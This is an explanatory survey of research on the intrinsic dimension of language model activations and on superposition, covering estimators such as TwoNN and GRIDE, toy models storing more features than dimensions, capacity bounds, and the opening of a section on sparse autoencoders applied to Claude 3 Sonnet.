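TwoNN is less reliable when the data are noisy. In *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) placed 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions and added a little noise to each coordinate. One number fixes a position on the spiral, so the true dimension is 1, but TwoNN gave 2.99. The nearest neighbours were so close that the noise accounted for most of the distance between them.

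Denti and colleagues' own estimator, GRIDE, looks further out. It compares the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distance to the 2k-th. The larger ball holds twice as many points, so the ratio μ is usually close to 2^(1/m). Its exact probability density is

f(μ) = m(μ^m − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k,k) μ^(m(2k−1)+1)],

where B is the beta function, which here is just a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. GRIDE picks the m that makes the observed ratios most probable, and with k = 1 it is the same as TwoNN. Researchers usually try several values of k and look for a range over which the estimate barely changes. If k is too small, noise raises the estimate, and if it is too large, the curvature of the surface distorts it.

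### A peak in the middle layers

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied GRIDE to the five models and three corpora that Nielsen and colleagues used to study hubs. All five models have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each corpus, in groups of 10,000, and recorded the last token's activation at every layer, because only that token can carry information about the whole sequence. They usually set k to about 32.

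The intrinsic dimension estimates were in the tens throughout. In four of the models, they rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had a second rise near the end, which was smaller than the first peak in every model except OLMo.

The first peak depends on what the model has learned. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each corpus, the estimates stayed low in every layer. Pythia had no peak before training, and one grew during training. In Pythia models with widths of 2,560, 4,096 and 5,120, the peak was higher in the larger models, but not in proportion to their width.

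Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the point where a model first completes an abstract analysis of the text. Part of their evidence comes from probes, small classifiers trained to recover a property of a sentence from its activation. Superficial properties, such as sentence length or the presence of a particular word, became harder to recover as the peak began. Within the peak, probes reached their best or near-best accuracy at detecting whether a sentence was grammatical, made sense, or put two events in a plausible order. Simple classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also reached their best or near-best accuracy there.

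Sequences that were nearest neighbours in the layers where intrinsic dimension peaked were often far apart in the first layer, but the peak layers of different models tended to have the same sequences as neighbours. An earlier peak also went with better next-token prediction. The rank correlation between the peak's onset and the model's average error was 0.65, but this was measured on 15 combinations of model and corpus that included only five models.

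These results show that the peak and the change in content happen at about the same depth, but not that the model needs the extra dimensions. Probe accuracy stays high after the peak, even though the estimated dimension has fallen, so a model can hold the same information in fewer dimensions. Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that restrict the dimension of particular layers. They also note that earlier work by Lucrezia Valeriani and colleagues, which averaged over all the tokens in a sequence, found the important semantic information in a run of low-dimensional layers instead.

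### Smaller models and other tasks

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) measured intrinsic dimension in six smaller models on Wikipedia text. The table gives its peak across layers as estimated by TwoNN and by MLE, an older estimator that uses more neighbours per point.

| Model | Width | Peak, TwoNN | Share of width (%) | Peak, MLE | Last layer, MLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
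| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 2.5 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 2.8 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 1.0 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 1.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The TwoNN peak stays near 20 while the width more than doubles, so it falls from almost 3 per cent of the width to 1 per cent. The shape matches what Cheng and colleagues found, but the value of 20 is less reliable because Mabrok had only about 1,800 activations per layer. Mabrok also took one from every token position, so many neighbours may come from the same passage.

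In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) estimated intrinsic dimensions of about 5 to 37 in 28 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Across layers, the estimates rose and fell sharply in the MLP outputs but changed more smoothly in the residual stream, often with no clear hump. On science questions, accuracy rose fastest just after the peak, a link that Joshi and colleagues describe as a correlation. These results differ in detail from accounts that place the peak in the residual stream itself.

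A higher estimate of intrinsic dimension does not reliably mean a better model. In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, Janapati and Ji (2024) adapted four models to eight tasks in two ways, either training them further on 1,000 examples or putting up to ten examples in the prompt. Further training gave higher accuracy on every task (on MNLI, 68 per cent against 43), but the models trained this way generally had lower intrinsic dimension.

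### Nouns, prepositions and neighbourhood size

The estimates also depend on which words the sample contains. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026), Osman, Baroni and Macocco compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, another model of width 4,096. Nouns had the higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the researchers used 25 words of each class, with 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension. The first result therefore doesn't show that nouns have more varied meanings.

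The explanation needs only some counting. Suppose a sample has N activations of w different words, with N/w activations for each word, and suppose that activations of the same word lie closer to each other than to those of other words. Let K be the rank of the farther neighbour that GRIDE uses, so K = 2k. Each activation has N/w − 1 others of the same word. If K is less than N/w, both neighbours can be the same word, and the estimate describes how a single word's activation varies with context. Once K reaches N/w, the farther neighbour has to be a different word. The crossover is therefore at

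w = N/K.

With 10,000 activations and K = 128, the farther neighbour must come from a different word once the sample contains about 78 distinct words. At about 156 words, the nearer neighbour must too, and from there on the estimate describes how words differ from each other.

The original sample had 43 prepositions, below the crossover, and 2,600 nouns, far above it. So it compared how much a preposition varies with context to how much nouns differ from one another. With 25 words each, both classes were below the crossover, and the result reversed. This means that prepositions vary in more ways with context than nouns do, but it doesn't show which class would score higher if all the neighbours were different words.

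Osman and colleagues tested the formula with samples of 1 to 10,000 different nouns and values of K from 16 to 512. In all eight models, the switch came where they had predicted. Their assumption about neighbours held almost perfectly in the early and middle layers, but less well towards the final layers. There, in the most varied samples, only 20 to 40 per cent of the neighbours that could have been the same word were.

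The mid-layer peak appeared on both sides of the crossover, so it is not an artefact of vocabulary. A second, sharper peak appeared in the late layers of samples near the crossover, and Osman and colleagues attribute it to neighbours changing from the same word to different words. The late rises that Cheng and colleagues saw may have a similar cause, since their sequences ended in a natural mixture of common and rare words.

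Vocabulary can't explain the effect of shuffling, because shuffling a corpus leaves the frequency of every word unchanged. Neighbourhood size (k) could be a confound, because Cheng and colleagues chose it separately for ordinary and shuffled text. For Llama on the novels, they used 32 for one and 128 for the other. But they used the same k for both kinds of text with Pythia on the novels and with OPT on Wikipedia.

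### Do the estimators find the true dimension?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that common estimators do not measure the true intrinsic dimension, and that even the rise and fall of the estimates across layers does not match how the true dimension changes.

They first drew 5,000 points evenly from balls of known dimension. TwoNN and MLE both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew rapidly as the true dimension increased. Both estimators assume that density is even out to the neighbours they use, which is plausible only if those neighbours are close. If 10,000 points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, a smaller ball that holds one point on average has a radius of 10,000^(−1/m) in m dimensions, which is 0.01 in 2 dimensions but 0.63 in 20 and 0.91 in 100. So in high dimensions even a point's nearest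 neighbour is usually far away, and a ball around the point that reaches this neighbour extends past the edge of the data, where there are no points.

A rough calculation suggests that, for Gaussian points at a width of 4,096, TwoNN would estimate a dimension of about 400, a tenth of the true value. Distances between these points are close to 90.5, with a standard deviation of a little under 1. Among the distances from one point to 10,000 others, the two smallest typically differ by about 0.2, or a quarter of 1 per cent, which gives the estimate of 400. Researchers' estimates for activations are about ten times lower still, so activations do not fill their space as Gaussian points would, although the exact number of dimensions they fill is unknown.

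Schulte and Rügamer's second argument is a theorem. A function is Lipschitz if it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a fixed factor. Such a function can flatten a surface into a line but not the reverse, so it never raises the intrinsic dimension. Nearly all components of a neural network are Lipschitz (attention is Lipschitz if its inputs are bounded). The true dimension therefore can't increase from one layer to the next, yet the estimates do increase in the early layers.

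This argument has a gap for language models. The theorem applies to a layer's whole input, the activations of all the tokens together, but Cheng and colleagues measured only the last token, as did Schulte and Rügamer in their own experiments on language models. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the last token's next activation, so the dimension of the last token's activations could truly rise without any rise in the dimension of all the tokens' activations together. The contradiction is more convincing for image networks, where researchers measure a layer's full output.

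The third argument does not have this gap. A model has a finite vocabulary, so there are only countably many possible texts, and each produces one activation at a given layer and position. A countable set of points has dimension zero because it contains no continuous surface, however densely the points are packed. Strictly speaking, then, the true intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations is zero in every layer.

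This is correct, but it is a bigger problem for the strict definition than for the measurements. A photograph printed in small enough dots is also zero-dimensional, and it is still useful to call it flat. Facco and colleagues wanted the number of directions in which the data vary appreciably at a chosen scale, not the dimension in the limit of infinitely small distances. That number can be well defined for a finite set of points, but a claim about it has to include the scale and the sample.

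Schulte and Rügamer also examined what drives the estimates in Llama, Mistral and Pythia. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. Adding the same amount to two distances brings their ratio closer to 1, which raises the estimate. The estimates also rose and fell with the entropy of the variance, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction. This entropy is higher when the variance is spread more evenly across directions. This suggests that the estimates peak in the layers where activations spread over the most directions. The link is plausible but not yet exact, because it rests on the two sets of curves looking alike.

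### Which claims about the peak survive

Estimates of intrinsic dimension rise towards the middle layers with three estimators, on both sides of the vocabulary crossover and in models from several families, although the rise is less clear in the residual stream on multiple-choice questions. The evidence also supports the claim that the rise depends on learning, because it does not appear in untrained models or on shuffled text.

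The exact height of the peak is not a reliable count of dimensions. Mabrok's models peak near 20 with one estimator and about 1,800 activations, but a larger or more varied sample could give a different number. Comparisons between types of text are meaningful only when the vocabularies are matched. Interpreting the peak as a sign of abstraction is reasonable but unproven. Testing it would take an experiment that changes the dimension and measures which abilities the model loses.

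### Low dimension and the interpreter

These estimates seem to contradict Olah, who argued that even the set of realistic inputs must be very high-dimensional, because a photograph can change in many independent ways. If a few dozen numbers describe how activations vary, the part of the space that matters may have only a few dozen dimensions.

But the experiments could hardly have detected the variety that Olah had in mind. His example compares a photograph with the same photograph after one small change. In a sample of 10,000 sequences from a large corpus, a sequence's nearest neighbour is almost always a different text with a similar activation, rather than the same text with one detail changed. Nearest-neighbour estimators can't count directions in which the sample contains no close neighbours. The estimates also describe only one token's activation at one layer, which may omit much of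 what varies in the input. So the low estimates neither refute nor support Olah.

A set with a true dimension of 20 would still be too large to check point by point, since ten values along each dimension give 10²⁰ combinations. But a dimension that low would help a model learn. DeepSeek-V4-Flash trained on 32 trillion tokens, enough to cover only 45 coordinates at two values each, but a 20-dimensional set at nearly five values per dimension. How much a model gains from this depends on the true dimension, which the estimators can't determine precisely.

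Low intrinsic dimension helps an interpreter less, because the low-dimensional set is curved and nobody knows its shape. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, yet it can wind through all 4,096 dimensions, so that no small set of fixed directions describes it. Mabrok found that small patches of the activations were almost flat, with only about a hundred-thousandth of the variance outside the best-fitting plane. About 20 directions might therefore describe nearly all the variance in one patch, but another patch could need a different 20 with different meanings, so a low local dimension still leaves room for a huge number of features.

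To use the low intrinsic dimension, a researcher would have to find the directions in each patch, work out what they mean, and learn how the patches fit together. TwoNN and GRIDE estimate only the number of directions.

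## Storing more features than dimensions: the toy models

A language model could have millions of features even if a patch of its activations varies in only about 20 ways, provided the model can recover that many features from a few thousand coordinates. Researchers can't check this directly in a language model, because nobody has a list of its features. Most of what they know comes from toy models, which are tiny networks trained on artificial data whose features the researchers chose.

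### Five features in two dimensions

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to squeeze a list of n feature strengths, x, into d numbers and then restore it. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get the activation h = Wx, and column i of W is the direction Wᵢ that stores feature i. To read feature i back, it takes the dot product of h with the same direction, adds a bias bᵢ and applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

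x′ᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ·h + bᵢ).

In the training data, each strength is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features, where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers gave to feature i.

With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on the sparsity S. When all the features were active all the time, it stored only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. At S = 0.8 it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At S = 0.9 it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. An otherwise identical network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

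The reason becomes clear when h is written out as a sum of directions:

Wᵢ·h = ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

The first term is the signal. The second is *interference*, the false signal that other active features add to the readout of feature i because their directions overlap with Wᵢ. Two features in opposite directions have a dot product of −1, so if only one is active, the other's readout is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. The pair therefore causes no error unless both are active. Without ReLU, there would be an error whenever either was active.

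Sparsity makes it rarer for features to be active at the same time. If each of five features is independently inactive with probability S, two or more are active together in 26 per cent of cases at S = 0.8 and 8 per cent at S = 0.9.

The pentagon also causes interference that ReLU does not remove. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, so an active feature adds a positive false signal to both of its neighbours. A negative bias can cancel this signal, and longer directions can make up for the bias's effect on the active feature. To remove the interference completely, the directions would need a length of 1.20 and the bias would have to be −0.45. A feature of strength 1 would then read correctly, but one of strength 0.5 would read as 0.28. Elhage and colleagues found that the trained networks had a slightly negative bias, a compromise between these two errors.

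A larger test used a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the network stored two features per dimension, in opposite pairs. Other features formed triangles (three in two dimensions), tetrahedra (four in three) or pentagons. The network switched between shapes abruptly. When one of the five features in a pentagon became about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the network stopped storing it and the other four formed two opposite pairs. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes another such transition, in which a toy model that is too narrow keeps only some of its features, even if all are alike, and a wider one keeps them all.

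Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly a quirk of their set-up, but the trade-off behind them is more general. Storing another feature removes the error of ignoring it but adds interference. The rarer the features are, the less error this interference causes.

### What counts as superposition

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition by two conditions. Every feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature, meaning that their dot product is not zero. There must also be a single decoder (any procedure for computing the strengths from the activation) that recovers every feature to a stated accuracy. They measure accuracy by

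R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the feature),

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average. Two slanted directions in a plane could meet both conditions, so the claim that a model stores more features than dimensions also requires a count: more than d features have to pass the test together.

Neither condition is about neurons, so neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features and two neurons. At first each neuron carries one feature, so the neurons' values are x₁ and x₂. Rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees changes the values to (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Both neurons are now polysemantic, since each responds to both features. But the two directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers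 the original values.

Neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on how this happens. The random initial weights sometimes make one neuron the best early match for several features, and noise or a penalty on activity can then keep those features on the same neuron.

Elhage and colleagues found that superposition can cause polysemantic neurons. When they added a ReLU to the middle layer of their toy model, giving it real neurons, each neuron represented a single feature as long as the features were often active. With rarer features, more neurons became polysemantic. Researchers who find such neurons in a language model still have to rule out other causes before attributing them to superposition.

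### Two features in one dimension, three in two

The smallest case of superposition has two features and one dimension. Suppose the features x₁ and x₂ are each independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores them in opposite directions, so the activation is h = x₁ − x₂. The ReLU decoder reads x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h).

This is correct if neither feature is active or if only one is. If both are active, h is 0 and the decoder reports that neither is. That happens with probability p², so the mean squared error for each feature is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), which gives

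R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.1 this is 0.89, and for p = 0.01 it is 0.99.

A linear decoder can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant, so its best possible R² is the squared correlation between x₁ and h. If each feature has variance v, h has variance 2v and its covariance with x₁ is v, so the squared correlation is v²/(v × 2v), or 1/2. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because h always contains as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. The linear decoder is better only when p is above 1/3.

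In this example, a linear probe would score 0.5 on a feature that is almost perfectly recoverable, so a low probe score does not show that a feature is missing.

Elhage and colleagues trained this two-feature network while varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. Depending on these values, the network left out the second feature, stored it in the same dimension as the first, or used the dimension for the second feature alone. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp.

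Two dimensions can store three features along unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so each pair of vectors has a dot product of −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, with strength t > 0, the stored vector's dot products with the three unit vectors are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers all three features exactly, whatever the value of t.

If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength t, the dot products are t/2, t/2 and −t. The ReLU decoder picks out the right features but halves their strengths. A more sophisticated decoder could recover the full strengths. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, using the three directions for red, green and blue. If a colour contains at most two of them, its point in the plane determines the amount of each.

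If all three features are equally active, their directions add up to zero. The activation is then the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Some interference only makes a simple readout fail, but interference like this destroys information.

### The least possible overlap

These small arrangements are as good as any. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared dot products, added up over all ordered pairs of different directions, come to at least

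n(n − d)/d.

To prove this, we can put all the dot products into an n × n table, G = WᵀW. Each direction has length 1, so the diagonal entries are all 1 and add up to n. The eigenvalues of G therefore also add up to n, and at most d of them are nonzero because the directions lie in d dimensions. If d numbers add up to n, their squares add up to at least n²/d, and to exactly n²/d when the numbers are all equal. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in G, so that sum is also at least n²/d. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal shows that the squares of the off-diagonal entries add up to at least n²/d − n, or n(n − d)/d.

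For the three directions at 120 degrees, the bound is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. They meet it exactly, because each of the six ordered pairs contributes 1/4. The pentagon also meets its bound of 7.5.

Dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives the average squared overlap, which is close to 1/d when n is much larger than d. Random directions average exactly 1/d, so in that case a careful arrangement has almost no advantage over a random one by this measure.

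The bound also shows that typical overlap depends far more on width than on the number of features. With 16,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2, the typical overlap is 1/√768, or 0.036. In 4,096 dimensions it is 0.016, regardless of the number of directions.

As more directions are added, the largest overlap between any one of them and the others grows slowly. The chance that two random directions in d dimensions overlap by more than ε falls roughly as e^(−ε²d/2), so with n directions this largest overlap is a little below √(2 ln n/d). It is about 0.15 for 16,000 directions in 768 dimensions and about 0.12 for ten trillion directions in 4,096 dimensions. The wider space can therefore hold more than 600 million times as many features, with less overlap between each feature and its nearest neighbour.

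### How wide a layer has to be

Interference from all the active features adds up, so it can be large even when each pair of features overlaps only slightly. The width a layer needs therefore depends on the number of features active at once, s, and on the decoder.

A short argument shows why a width of order s² log n is enough for a linear readout, as Garg and colleagues found. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/s, then s active features with strengths between −1 and 1 can disturb any readout by less than ε in total. Random directions overlap this little once d is about 4 ln n/(ε/s)², or 4s² ln n/ε². The factor s² appears because all s features may interfere with the same sign, so each overlap has to be s times smaller, and the required width grows as the inverse square of the overlap.

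The proof that no linear readout can work with much less width starts from the table of dot products between the n reading directions and the n storing directions. The entries must be close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere, but in d dimensions the table's rank is at most d. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table of such low rank can't be that close to the identity, and the same holds for any large enough block of it. Large off-diagonal entries must therefore occur throughout the table, and some feature must have at least 2s others that each disturb its readout by more than ε/s. At least s of these shift the readout in the same direction, so if they are all active together, the error exceeds ε.

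The guarantee is demanding because it covers every combination of s features, even the worst. For a million features at d = 4,096, with errors of up to 0.5 allowed, the argument from random directions guarantees recovery only up to s = 4.

The combinations of features that occur in practice are rarely the worst ones. If the overlaps are as often positive as negative, the interference from s active features mostly cancels, and its typical size is √(s/d). For n = 1 million on-or-off features and d = 4,096, a rough calculation shows that nearly all readouts stay on the correct side of 0.5 up to s = d/(8 ln n), or about 37. Similarly, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that if the active features are chosen randomly and the directions are evenly spread, a ReLU readout identifies exactly which features are active, with high probability, for s up to the order of d/log n. For worst-case combinations,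 they could guarantee correct readouts only for s up to about √d, and slightly less for random directions.

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that recovers a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries, needs the least width of all. Its decoder uses optimisation to choose the list of feature strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation. If the stored directions are suitable, as random ones usually are, a width of the order of s log(n/s) is enough to recover exactly every list of n feature strengths in which at most s features are active.

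| Readout | Order of width needed | Value for s = 100, n = 1,000,000 | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed dot product per feature | s² log n | 138,000 | Every strength to within ε, for all combinations |
| Dot product, bias and ReLU | s log n | 1,400 | Which on-or-off features are active, for nearly all random combinations |
| Sparse optimisation | s log(n/s) | 920 | Exact strengths for all combinations, if the activation contains nothing else |

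The values in the third column leave out constant factors, which can be large, so only the contrast between them is meaningful.

The last row is close to what a counting argument suggests, since specifying which s of n features are active takes on the order of s log(n/s) bits. But the first two rows are the better guide to what the next layer of a language model can use. A neuron reading the residual stream takes one dot product, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function, whereas the decoder in the last row solves an optimisation problem. Garg and colleagues proved that adding a bias and a nonlinear function to each readout hardly reduces the width needed if the readout has to work for every combination of active features. The second row does better because it allows the readout to fail on some combinations. A researcher can use the slower decoder to interpret the model, but needs to know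 the stored directions first.

These guarantees are consistent with the linear cap of 1/2, because R² under a linear readout is a poor guide to whether the model can use features that are rarely active. Shi and colleagues give a bound that extends this cap. For n uncorrelated features of equal variance, the average R² of any linear readout is at most d/n, which is 0.004 for a million features at d = 4,096. But if ten features are active at a time, the typical interference is only √(10/4,096), or 0.05, so active features read about 1, inactive ones read about 0, and the two are easy to tell apart. The R² is low because each feature is active only once in 100,000 cases. Its variance is therefore about 0.00001, while interference of 0.05 has a variance about 240 times as large. A threshold removes nearly all of this error.

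### Many features, few local dimensions

The same sparsity assumption explains how a model with a huge number of features could have a low intrinsic dimension. Ivanitskiy and colleagues model every activation as a sum of at most s of n feature directions, each with a positive strength. If 20 particular features are active in some text, each can become slightly stronger or weaker, so the activation can vary in 20 independent ways. Inactive features don't add to this number. Near that activation, the set of possible activations is therefore flat and 20-dimensional, even if n is a million and the activation space has 4,096 dimensions.

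A different text activates a different 20 features and lies on a different flat piece. There are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 features from a million, so the pieces together can extend into all 4,096 dimensions. Mabrok's finding that small patches of real activations are almost flat is consistent with this.

The measured values of around 20 are not a reliable count of active features, however. The estimators rely on nearest neighbours, and in a sample of 10,000 activations these usually lie on different flat pieces, because hardly any two activations would have exactly the same active set. Features that are only on or off would not create flat pieces, because their strength does not vary. The argument does show that low estimates of intrinsic dimension are not evidence against a large number of features.

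It also makes the interpreter's task look more feasible. In superposition, all the patches draw on one list of n directions, so someone who had learned the list could interpret any patch. If each patch had its own unrelated set of directions, they would have to learn a new set for every patch.

### Features that occur together

The theory so far treats features as independent, but in real text they are not. A passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas.

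Elhage and colleagues ran small tests with features whose activity was linked. Features that were always active together took perpendicular directions if there was room, since any interference between them would occur every time. Without enough room, they lay side by side, and when features were less sparse, a linked pair merged into a single direction that represented both. Features that were never active together took opposite directions, where neither could disrupt the other.

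Prieto and colleagues used the same network on data with the correlations of real text. They took the 10,000 most common words in WikiText-103, leaving out words such as "the" and "of", and cut the corpus into about 1.8 million chunks. Each word was a feature, set to 1 if it occurred in the chunk and 0 if not. The network had to compress these 10,000 features into a few hundred dimensions and then reconstruct them.

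Interference could be useful here. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together and their directions overlap positively, an active "December" raises the readout of "Christmas", usually when "Christmas" is also present. When it is absent, a negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal. The clearest case involved words connected with the Beatles. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it received that word alone. In real chunks, where related words were present, R² was above 0.5, and the context improved the readout in 81 per cent of the chunks that contained "Beatles".

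At a width of 200, words with related meanings formed clusters. At 800 the clusters were weaker, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which penalises large weights. Filtering out interference requires a direction of length about 1 for each of the n features, so the squared lengths add up to about n. A solution that relies on shared patterns in the data needs a total of only d, so weight decay favours it. Language models usually train with weight decay, so it could favour the same kind of solution in them.

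One network could use both methods. In a test at width 800, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5, while another 4,073 words needed the ReLU. More than half of the vocabulary was in neither group. The data are also much simpler than a language model's features, since a list of the words in a passage ignores their order, and the network only has to copy its input.

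Language models, too, sometimes give related features overlapping directions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compared feature directions with human ratings and found that models align related features in ways that reflect their meanings. The study covers a fairly small set of features, but it is evidence against the idea that models make all their features as perpendicular as possible. Near-perpendicular directions are therefore a poor test for superposition. When features outnumber dimensions, their directions only have to overlap, contrary to Guha's argument that they must be nearly perpendicular. How much they overlap depends on which features occur together.

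### Computing costs more than storing

A layer has to preserve existing features and compute new ones, such as "the text is French and a quotation is open".

Elhage and colleagues tested this with the absolute value function. Feature strengths could now be negative, and the network had to output |xᵢ| for every feature. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When the features were sparse and outnumbered the neurons, the trained network shared neurons among features. In one arrangement the researchers traced, a neuron used for one feature also raised the output for another. A second neuron pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU removed the error by setting it to zero.

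Shi and colleagues describe a theorem by Adler and Shavit on the limits of sharing dimensions. The inputs are on-or-off features, at most two of which are active at once. The outputs are n ANDs, each of which is 1 if both features in a particular pair are active. Storing the n outputs takes a width on the order of log n. Suppose one network design must be able to produce the outputs in any order, depending on its parameters. There are n! possible orders, so the parameters must hold about n log n bits. A few d × d matrices with a fixed number of bits per entry hold on the order of d² bits, so the width d must be at least about √(n log n). Ignoring constant factors, storing a million outputs takes a width of roughly 20, while computing them takes more than 4,000.

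Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to this limit. But the limit applies to a design that can produce any order, and one particular computation may need a much smaller network. Hänni and colleagues showed this for the ANDs of all pairs of features. They connected each neuron to a random selection of features and set its bias so that it fires when at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both features of a pair then gives that pair's AND. For n features, the width grows only as the eighth power of log n, slower than any power of n. But for a million features this is about 25 billion neurons, so we can learn little from the construction about networks of realistic size.

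Training doesn't necessarily find such solutions. Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to compute ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 features. The network seemed to compute in superposition, because its error was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features into each other's target outputs, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. On the corrected task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a network trained on squared error handles half the features and ignores the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network handled all 100, with each feature using five to seven of the 50 neurons. So whether a network learns to compute in superposition can depend on the exponent in its loss, whereas squared error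 was enough to make the 2022 network store features in superposition.

### The evidence from language models

In one narrow sense, every language model with more tokens than dimensions uses superposition. Solar Open 2 has 196,608 token embeddings in 4,096 dimensions. If "the current token is *cup*" counts as a feature, the embedding layer stores 48 times as many features as it has dimensions. A decoder can recover them all as long as no two tokens have the same embedding. This is the easiest case, because exactly one of these features is active at a time. The more interesting claim is that deeper layers store many features that are active together, but the evidence for that is indirect.

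Part of the evidence comes from older word vectors. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite work by Arora and colleagues in which the vector for "tie" was a sum of more basic directions, including one near words for clothing and another near words about competition results. This shows that a word's meanings can combine by addition, as the theory assumes, though in a much simpler model.

Shi and colleagues also discuss a study by Gurnee and colleagues of the Pythia language models, in which single neurons in the early layers responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated word sequences. For one compound, adding the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from other combinations of the same tokens. Gurnee and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, but they did not try to show that the models had more features than neurons, and the neurons might have been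 responding to some finer property that the sequences shared.

The most frequently cited evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks used to look for a model's unknown features. Guha considers their results direct evidence of superposition, because they have found millions of interpretable directions in models with only thousands of dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), written several months later, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. The more cautious view is better supported, because researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Shi and colleagues point out that a dictionary with 30 million entries does not establish that a model has 30 million features, since many entries may overlap or describe parts of the same feature.

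*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) claims only that the toy models prove superposition occurs in at least some situations. The capacity theorems show that a few thousand dimensions are enough for a vast number of features, provided that few are active at once. It would therefore be surprising if language models didn't use superposition, given how many different things they can write about. To demonstrate superposition in a real model, researchers would have to fix in advance a list of more features than the model's activations have dimensions, then recover all of them from those activations with one decoder, to a stated accuracy. They would also have to change the features and observe the output to show that the model uses what the decoder finds.

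## Reading Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder

If a model stores features in superposition, a researcher with a dictionary of the feature directions could describe an activation as a short list of features and their strengths instead of thousands of numbers. The dictionary might need millions of entries, but few would be active for any one token, and the researcher would have to name each entry only once.

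A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to learn such a dictionary from a large sample of unlabeled activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (first published in May 2024 and reissued as a preprint in 2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to their model Claude 3 Sonnet. They call the dictionary entries "features", but it is disputed whether these match the features the model itself uses.

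### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The *encoder* gives each entry i a strength

fᵢ = ReLU(Eᵢ·h + bᵢ),

where h is the activation, Eᵢ is the direction that the entry reads from, and bᵢ is a bias. The *decoder* multiplies each entry's own direction, Dᵢ, by its strength and adds up the results, together with a constant vector c:

ĥ = c + Σ fᵢDᵢ.

Training minimises the average of

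‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖Dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active entries, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the factor ‖Dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

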